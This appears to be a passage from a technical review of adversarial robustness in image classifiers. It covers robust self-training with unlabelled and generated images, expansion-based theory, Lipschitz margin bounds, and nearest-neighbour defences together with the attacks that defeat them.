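They used TRADES, a form of adversarial training, for the last step. Its loss is the ordinary error on each image plus a penalty for the largest change in output that a perturbation within the budget can cause. The penalty is nearly the same as in virtual adversarial training, but TRADES uses a ten-step attack to find the change.

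The unlabelled images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures found through web searches. Other researchers had created CIFAR-10 by picking and labelling pictures from this collection. Most pictures in the collection don't belong to any of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so Carmon and colleagues trained a network to recognise those classes and an eleventh class for everything else. After removing pictures that were close to a test image, they kept the 50,000 that the network assigned most confidently to each CIFAR-10 class. The table gives percentages for an L-infinity budget of 8/255, under an attack that they tuned against their own model.

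| Training method | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | none | 84.9 | 55.4 |
| Adapted virtual adversarial training | 500,000 | 83.2 | 56.5 |
| Robust self-training | 500,000 | 89.7 | 62.5 |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | 96.4 | 0 |

Robust self-training scored just over 5 points higher than the best earlier result, 57.4%, which came from a network first trained on ImageNet. In the last row, ordinary self-training used the same images and pseudo-labels but produced a network with no robustness. So the half a million extra images improved robustness only when the method also trained the network to keep its predictions stable around them.

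The adapted virtual adversarial training trained the network to keep its predictions stable, but it used the unlabelled images without fixed labels and improved robustness only a little. Carmon and colleagues suggest that fixing the pseudo-labels in advance matters because they are already accurate. The network that produced them classified 96.0% of test images correctly, while a network partway through robust training is right much less often and has only its own predictions to learn from.

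The gains depended more on the number of images than on the number of labels. With 100,000 unlabelled images, the gain was about half as large as with 500,000. With 500,000 unlabelled images and only 8,000 labels, robust self-training still beat the paper's supervised networks trained on all 50,000 labels. SVHN, a collection of house-number images, allows a direct comparison of pseudo-labels with true labels because its 531,000 extra images are labelled. Accuracy under attack was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% when they had pseudo-labels, and 86.4% when they had their true labels.

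Uesato and colleagues ran a similar comparison on CIFAR-10. With 4,000 labelled images, the best supervised method had 32.5% accuracy under a 20-step attack. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1%, and adding the same images with their labels raised it to 55.5%, so the labels of the extra images hardly mattered. They report that the unlabelled images gave over 95% of the benefit of labelled ones, but by their figures the share is about 94% (21.6 of 23.0 points), and about 91% on SVHN. The higher number seems to come from dividing the accuracies instead of the gains.

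Uesato and colleagues also replaced half of the pseudo-labels with random wrong classes. Accuracy under attack fell by less than 10 points and stayed 8 points above the best supervised result. In ordinary training, clean accuracy was much more sensitive to wrong pseudo-labels, falling by nearly 0.8 points for each additional percentage point of errors. The researchers think this is because the network mainly learns stability from the extra images, which it can do even when the labels are wrong.

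Some of the gain disappears under stronger attacks. Uesato and colleagues used the full CIFAR-10 training set and 200,000 pictures from Tiny Images. With the same network, they beat TRADES by 5.07 points under the 20-step attack, but by only 0.77 points under a stronger attack that tries each wrong class in turn. A network about three times as deep raised the lead under the stronger attack to 3.72 points, but they did not train TRADES at that depth, so depth may account for part of that lead. Robust self-training had a larger advantage, but Carmon and colleagues did not test it against the stronger attack.

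### Generated images

The web has a limited supply of relevant pictures. When Uesato and colleagues increased the number of pictures from 200,000 to 500,000, accuracy under the stronger attack fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. They attribute the drop to the larger share of pictures that belong to none of the ten classes. An image generator does not have this limit. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, which Bartoldson and colleagues built in 2024, used 300 million generated images. Its robust accuracy is about 11 points higher than that of robust self-training in 2019, which was tested against a less demanding attack.

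These 11 points do not measure how much the generated images contribute, because the two networks also differ in size and training. If the generator was trained only on the labelled images, its output contains no new observations of the world, so any benefit must come from the assumptions built into it about how images vary between the training examples. Those assumptions may not match real photographs.

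### Clusters, numbers or smoothing?

These gains can't come mainly from clusters supplying missing labels, which is how clusters help in most semi-supervised learning. Carmon and colleagues' pseudo-labels came from a network that had seen only labelled images, and Uesato and colleagues still gained 8 points when about half the pseudo-labels were wrong. Clusters may still have helped, because choosing the pictures that a classifier is most confident about leaves out the ambiguous ones. The 500,000 pictures are therefore probably better clustered than photographs in general. Nobody in these studies tried training on the same number of pictures from near the boundary instead.

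In *Explaining Adversarial Vulnerability with a Data Sparsity Hypothesis*, Paknezhad, Ngo and colleagues (2022) come close to claiming that only smoothing matters, not where the extra points lie. They attribute fragility to the large empty regions around the data, where nothing in training determines the network's output. To fill these regions, they add strong Gaussian noise to the training images and use the results as unlabelled points. They then penalise the slope of the network's output between each point and others nearby. On CIFAR-10, with 128 to 512 labelled images per class, the noisy images made networks almost as robust as the same number of pictures from Tiny Images did.

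This is weak evidence against the value of real images. Paknezhad and colleagues used one unlabelled point for each labelled one, so at most 5,120 pictures, about 1% of what Carmon and colleagues used. They also counted only images that the network had classified correctly before the attack, and they used simple attacks. Accuracy can depend heavily on the attack. In another of their results, a CIFAR-10 network they trained against single-step attacks had 80% accuracy under a single-step attack and 2.3% under a multi-step one.

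With more data, robustness depends partly on where the extra points lie. When Uesato and colleagues replaced the 32,000 unlabelled CIFAR-10 images with pictures from Tiny Images, accuracy under attack was 48.6% instead of 54.1%. The Tiny Images pictures still provided about three quarters of the gain from the CIFAR-10 images.

The remaining explanation is the number of images, but extra images don't improve robustness by giving each test image a closer neighbour of its own class. If CIFAR-10 behaves like a 28-dimensional manifold, as Prach and Lampert's measurements imply, then adding 500,000 images reduces the distance to the nearest one from about 9 to about 8.3. Adding 300 million reduces it to about 6.6, which is still thirteen times the usual L2 budget. The gains in robust accuracy are far too large to be explained by such small changes in distance.

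The two-Gaussian model shows how more examples can help without bringing neighbours closer. In the worked example, two inputs of the same class are typically about 1,400 apart, while the largest allowed perturbation has an L2 length of 50, so no learner could rely on close neighbours. The extra examples help by averaging out noise in the weights that the attacker would otherwise exploit. Something similar probably happens with photographs, where training on more images helps a network separate patterns that hold across a whole class from those that appear in its training set by chance.

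## Do neighbourhoods in learned features protect a classifier?

Neighbours in pixel space are poor guides to a photograph's class, but photographs cluster by class in a network's internal features, the numbers that one of its layers outputs for an image. Wang, Chen and Hero (2021), in *Deep Adversarially-Enhanced k-Nearest Neighbors*, classified CIFAR-10 photographs by a vote among the nearest training images in two later layers of an ordinary network. The vote was 91.8% accurate, compared with about 34% for a vote on raw pixels and 92.2% for the network itself.

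Those features were learned with labels, but features learned without labels also help. Laplace learning on such features reached 66.6% accuracy with 160 labels per class, nearly twice the accuracy of classifying by pixel neighbours with 5,000. If slightly altered photographs stayed in their clusters, the argument for robustness would hold with features in place of pixels.

### Label propagation on deep features

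Iscen, Tolias and colleagues (2019), in *Label Propagation for Deep Semi-supervised Learning*, let the features and the propagated labels improve each other:

1. Train a network on the labelled images alone.
2. Compute the features of all training images, scale them to length 1, and link each image to its 50 nearest neighbours.
3. Spread the labels over this graph with the method of Zhou and colleagues.
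4. Train the network for one pass on all images, using the propagated labels, and return to step 2.

In step 4, images with uncertain labels get less weight. The weight is 1 if an image's propagated scores all fall on one class, and 0 if they are spread evenly over all ten.

The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10 test images in per cent. In the middle column, the network's own predictions replace the propagated labels.

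| Labelled images | Labelled images only | Network's own predictions | Propagated labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 49.1 | 35.2 | 32.4 |
| 1,000 | 40.0 | 23.8 | 22.0 |
| 4,000 | 21.6 | 13.2 | 12.7 |

Most of the gain comes from using the unlabelled images at all. The graph adds 2.8 points with 500 labels and only 0.5 with 4,000. On a harder collection with 100 classes and 40 labels per class, propagation lowered the error rate only from 74.8% to 70.3%, probably because the features were too poor at the start for the graph to help much. All of these figures are for unaltered images.

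### Neighbours by shared augmentation

Two theories explain why clusters in features can match classes even though photographs are far apart in pixel space. Both define neighbours using augmentations, changes such as crops and colour shifts that leave the subject recognisable.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, let B(x) be the set of all images within a small distance r of some augmentation of x. Two images are neighbours if their sets overlap, and N(V) contains all neighbours of the images in V. A class with distribution P satisfies (a, c)-expansion if

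P(N(V)) ≥ min(c × P(V), 1) for every set V with P(V) ≤ a

So every small part of the class has a neighbourhood at least c times its own size. A further assumption, separation, is that the true class changes within B(x) for at most a small share μ of images x.

The learner starts from pseudo-labels, some of them wrong. It looks for a classifier that fits them and also gives the same answer throughout each B(x). If the expansion factor is above 3 and the pseudo-labels are wrong on less than a third of each class, then

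error ≤ 2/(c − 1) × pseudo-label error + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where c is now the smaller of the expansion factor and 1 divided by the worst pseudo-label error in any class. With an expansion factor of 6, pseudo-labels that are wrong on 10% of every class, and μ = 0.1%, the bound is about 4.2%. The error falls because each wrongly labelled region borders a larger, correctly labelled one, and a classifier that can't change its answer between neighbours has to side with one of them.

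Expansion concerns all possible images, so the training images need not be close together. In one of Wei and colleagues' examples, each class is a d-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation 1/√d in every direction. When d is 3,072, two sampled points are typically 1.41 apart, while neighbours are at most 0.018 apart, so no sample of realistic size would contain a pair of neighbours. Yet any region that holds half of the class has a neighbourhood that holds at least three quarters of it.

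This is the same isoperimetric effect that put errors close to most points on Gilmer and colleagues' spheres, and it can hurt as well as help. Suppose an ordinary classifier errs on 10% of a class whose expansion factor is 6. At least 60% of the class then consists of neighbours of misclassified images. Expansion helps only because the learner must also keep its answers constant across B(x), and Wei and colleagues measure constancy at the worst point of B(x), as an attacker would. B(x) includes every change to x of length up to r, so robustness to those changes is already required by the training objective rather than provided by the clusters.

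The evidence for expansion in images is suggestive. Wei and colleagues took misclassified pictures from BigGAN, an image generator, and searched the generator's possible outputs for correctly classified neighbours. Some were much closer than the nearest of 100,000 sampled pictures. But a generator whose output varies continuously produces close neighbours almost automatically, and real photographs may not be connected in this way.

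HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, study features learned without any labels. Their augmentation graph has a node for every augmented version of every possible image. The weight of an edge is

w(x, x′) = the average over natural images z of A(x|z) × A(x′|z)

where A(x|z) is the probability that augmenting z produces x. Two crops of the same cat picture have an edge between them even if they share no pixels. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog almost never do, because hardly any picture could produce both.

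Nobody could store this graph, but a network can learn from it by minimising

−2 × average of f(x)·f(x⁺) + average of (f(x)·f(x⁻))²

Here f gives the features, x and x⁺ are augmentations of the same image, and x⁻ is an augmentation of an independently drawn image. HaoChen and colleagues prove that the best f recovers the leading eigenvectors of the graph's normalised weight matrix, up to a linear transformation. These eigenvectors are the same kind of smooth patterns that Belkin and Niyogi computed from a graph Laplacian.

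A linear classifier on these features then has an error of at most about α/ρ², ignoring constants and logarithms, if there are more than twice as many features as clusters. Here α is the error of predicting the class from one augmented image, and ρ measures how hard the clusters are to split. In any division of the graph into one more piece than it has clusters, at least one piece has a fraction ρ or more of its edge weight on edges to other pieces. If α is one in a million and ρ is 0.01, α/ρ² is 1%.

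The neighbourhoods in this theory contain random crops, colour changes, blur or noise, and the classifier takes a majority vote over augmentations of the input. Rare failures therefore hardly affect the vote, but an attacker needs only one. For example, random changes barely moved the score of the linear cat-and-dog classifier, but designed changes of the same size flipped its answer. If the augmentation is Gaussian noise, the majority vote is a form of randomised smoothing and can protect the classifier, but the protection comes from the vote over noise.

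### From a margin in features to a radius in pixels

How far can someone change an image before its feature neighbours change class? Let φ be the function that turns an image into features, and L its Lipschitz constant. Let a be the distance in feature space from the input to the nearest training example of its own class, and b the distance to the nearest example of any other class. By the half-difference rule for nearest-neighbour classifiers, the prediction stays correct as long as the features move by less than (b − a)/2. Changing the input by δ moves the features by at most L × ‖δ‖, so the prediction is safe if

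‖δ‖ < (b − a) / (2L)

Tight, well-separated clusters make b − a large, but they put no limit on L.

Prach and Lampert's cube shows that a large margin in feature space can give only a small safe radius in input space. The last coordinate of each input is its label, +1 or −1, multiplied by 0.01. If the only feature is 1,000 times that coordinate, every example has a feature of exactly +10 or −10, so a is 0 and b is 20. But L is 1,000, so the safe radius is 10/1,000 = 0.01. This bound is exact, because a change of 0.01 can move the feature to zero. Multiplying the feature by another 1,000 would widen the margin by the same factor without changing the radius. A classifier that uses the other coordinates can withstand changes of almost 1.

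If features have length 1, as in Iscen and colleagues' graph, no two are more than 2 apart, so b − a is at most 2. Even with perfect clusters, L would then have to be at most 2 to guarantee robustness to perturbations up to the usual L2 size of 0.5. The layer-by-layer bound on L for AlexNet was about 790,000.

A global constant is often too pessimistic, since only the slope near the input matters. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (Lassance, Gripon and colleagues, 2019) defines a local version, the largest slope within a distance r of the data. Replacing L with this local constant gives a valid bound for changes smaller than r. The constants of successive layers multiply, so six layers that each double distances can stretch a perturbation 64-fold. A deep layer may therefore have wider gaps between the classes but a smaller safe radius.

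Lassance and colleagues estimated the local Lipschitz constants of several CIFAR-10 networks by adding random noise to 100 training images. An ordinary network had the largest constant, while an adversarially trained network and one with a built-in Lipschitz limit had the smallest. Random noise misses the steepest directions, so the ranking of the networks is more informative than the estimated values.

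### Defences based on neighbours

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, proposed a method that finds the 75 training images whose features are closest to the input's at each layer of a network. It pools the labels of these neighbours across all layers to make a prediction. It also computes a credibility score by comparing the disagreement among the neighbours with the disagreement for held-out, unaltered images. Papernot and McDaniel hoped that an adversarial example would still have neighbours of its true class in the early layers, or at least receive a low credibility score.

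The method recovered some of the accuracy lost to attacks on the underlying network. On MNIST, an attack that makes changes just large enough to fool the network reduced the network's accuracy to 0.7%, but the neighbour vote was still 94.4% accurate. Under a multi-step attack that changed each pixel by up to 0.25, the vote was only 16.8% accurate.

Papernot and McDaniel also attacked the vote directly, by matching an image's first-layer features to those of an image from another class. The attack succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST digits with a perturbation of 0.3 per pixel, and on 70.0% of SVHN house numbers with 0.1. They argued that the successful images had become ambiguous or had really changed class.

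Their attack was stricter than necessary, because an attacker only has to change which label wins the vote. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, targeted the vote directly. Counting neighbours gives no gradient to follow, so they replaced the count with a smooth function that takes roughly one value for training images within a typical neighbour distance and roughly another for those beyond it. They then moved the input towards a group of training images from another class, in all layers at once. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.2 per pixel, deep nearest neighbours had an accuracy of 88.9% under the earlier attack and 17.4% under the new one.

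In the same study, a classifier using neighbours in deep features had higher clean accuracy than one using neighbours in raw pixels, 98.8% against 95.7%. But successful L2 attacks needed an average change of only 2.2 to fool the deep version, compared with 6.6 for the pixel version. The attacks were heuristic and may have come closer to the smallest possible change for one version than for the other. Still, the threefold difference suggests that using learned features made the neighbourhoods more fragile on MNIST.

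Credibility scores didn't reliably detect the attack either. One version of the attack reduced accuracy to 0.6% while keeping the average credibility at 0.38, compared with 0.66 for unaltered digits. Sitawarin and Wagner concluded that a threshold strict enough to catch their attacks would also reject many ordinary images. *AdvKnn* (2019) reports another attack that succeeded more often with smaller changes and also evaded detection by credibility scores.

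The neighbourhoods may have been too sparse. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, tested denser neighbourhoods on ImageNet, using up to 50 billion web images. They reasoned that adversarial perturbations push an image off the manifold, and that replacing it with real images brings it back. Their method finds the 50 nearest web images in feature space and averages the network's predictions for them. The table gives accuracy in per cent for perturbations whose L2 norm is 6% of the image's. The attacker used the same network but did not know about the search.

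| Images to search | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 76.1 | 3.8 |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1 | 28.6 |
| 1 billion with relevant hashtags | 68.1 | 46.2 |
| 50 billion chosen at random | 67.6 | 42.7 |

Searching more images improved the defence, as did searching more relevant ones, although the largest search also used more heavily compressed features. But the defence gave only limited protection when Dubey and colleagues let the attacker search the same images and target the features. If an attack moves an image to the wrong place in feature space, the search starts from there and retrieves the wrong neighbours, even from a billion images. The defence still worked when the attacker's images overlapped little with the defender's, so it depends on keeping the defender's images secret.

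### Building clusters into the hidden layers

Another approach is to train the hidden layers so that their features cluster more tightly. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Enforcing Local and Global Compactness* adds three kinds of penalty to adversarial training. The local penalty keeps the features of an image and its adversarial version close together. The global penalty pulls the features of images in the same class together and pushes different classes slightly apart. The third enforces the cluster assumption through entropy minimisation and virtual adversarial training.

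On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.325 per pixel, a network with adversarial training alone was 88.1% accurate under attack. Adding the local, global and cluster penalties in turn raised this to 91.4%, 94.5% and 95.0%. The largest gain came from the local penalty, which makes features stable but does not cluster the classes. The global penalty, which pulls classes together, added nearly as much, but to a network that was already fairly stable. The experiment did not test clustering without adversarial training.

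The gains were less consistent on CIFAR-10. Under a 20-step attack with the usual budget, a small network improved from 33.1% to 37.7%, but a larger one improved only from 44.1% to 44.7%. When TRADES was used to generate the adversarial examples, the larger network improved from 37.5% to 40.2%. The larger network was also trained without the entropy penalty, so its cluster term was only a smoothness penalty. All the attacks were closely related multi-step gradient attacks, and the gains might be smaller under a more varied test such as AutoAttack.

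### When the reply is circular

Keeping the neighbour vote while changing how the network is trained can show whether clusters or stable features provide the protection. Wang and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10. They attacked the network's output, not the vote, using ten steps and a budget of 8/255.

| Training of the network | Method of prediction | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
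| Ordinary | network output | 92.2 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary | neighbour vote | 91.8 | 0.06 |
| Adversarial | network output | 85.6 | 31.6 |
| Adversarial | neighbour vote | 79.9 | 46.7 |

Ordinary training produced the better clusters, as the vote's accuracy on clean images shows, but they gave no protection. With adversarial training, the vote was less accurate on clean images but far more accurate under attack, where it beat the network's own output by 15 points. An attack designed for the vote, like Sitawarin and Wagner's, would probably reduce that lead.

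The layers of the ordinary network follow the same pattern. In later layers, the vote was more accurate on clean images but less accurate under attack. Dubey and colleagues also found this trade-off on ImageNet. They suggest that early features are more robust because a small perturbation has grown little by the time it reaches them.

The appeal to learned features is therefore circular if the only evidence for it is that classes cluster on unaltered images. It assumes that an altered image keeps nearly the same features, which is most of what a robust classifier needs. The argument is no longer circular if something else, such as adversarial training or a Lipschitz limit, restricts how far the features can move. Clustering still matters in that case, because features can be stable without separating the classes. For example, a network that gives every image the same features has L = 0, but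 b − a is also zero.

Adversarial training may not be the only source of stable features. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) suggests that features learned without labels can also be more robust than those of an ordinary classifier. Large pretrained encoders such as CLIP are obvious candidates. Salvatore and colleagues found that CLIP's class regions extend in nearly every direction of image space, which is discouraging, but they did not measure how well a neighbour vote on CLIP's features withstands an attack. The attack in such a test would have to target the vote itself, since deep nearest neighbours looked strong on MNIST until they were attacked that way.
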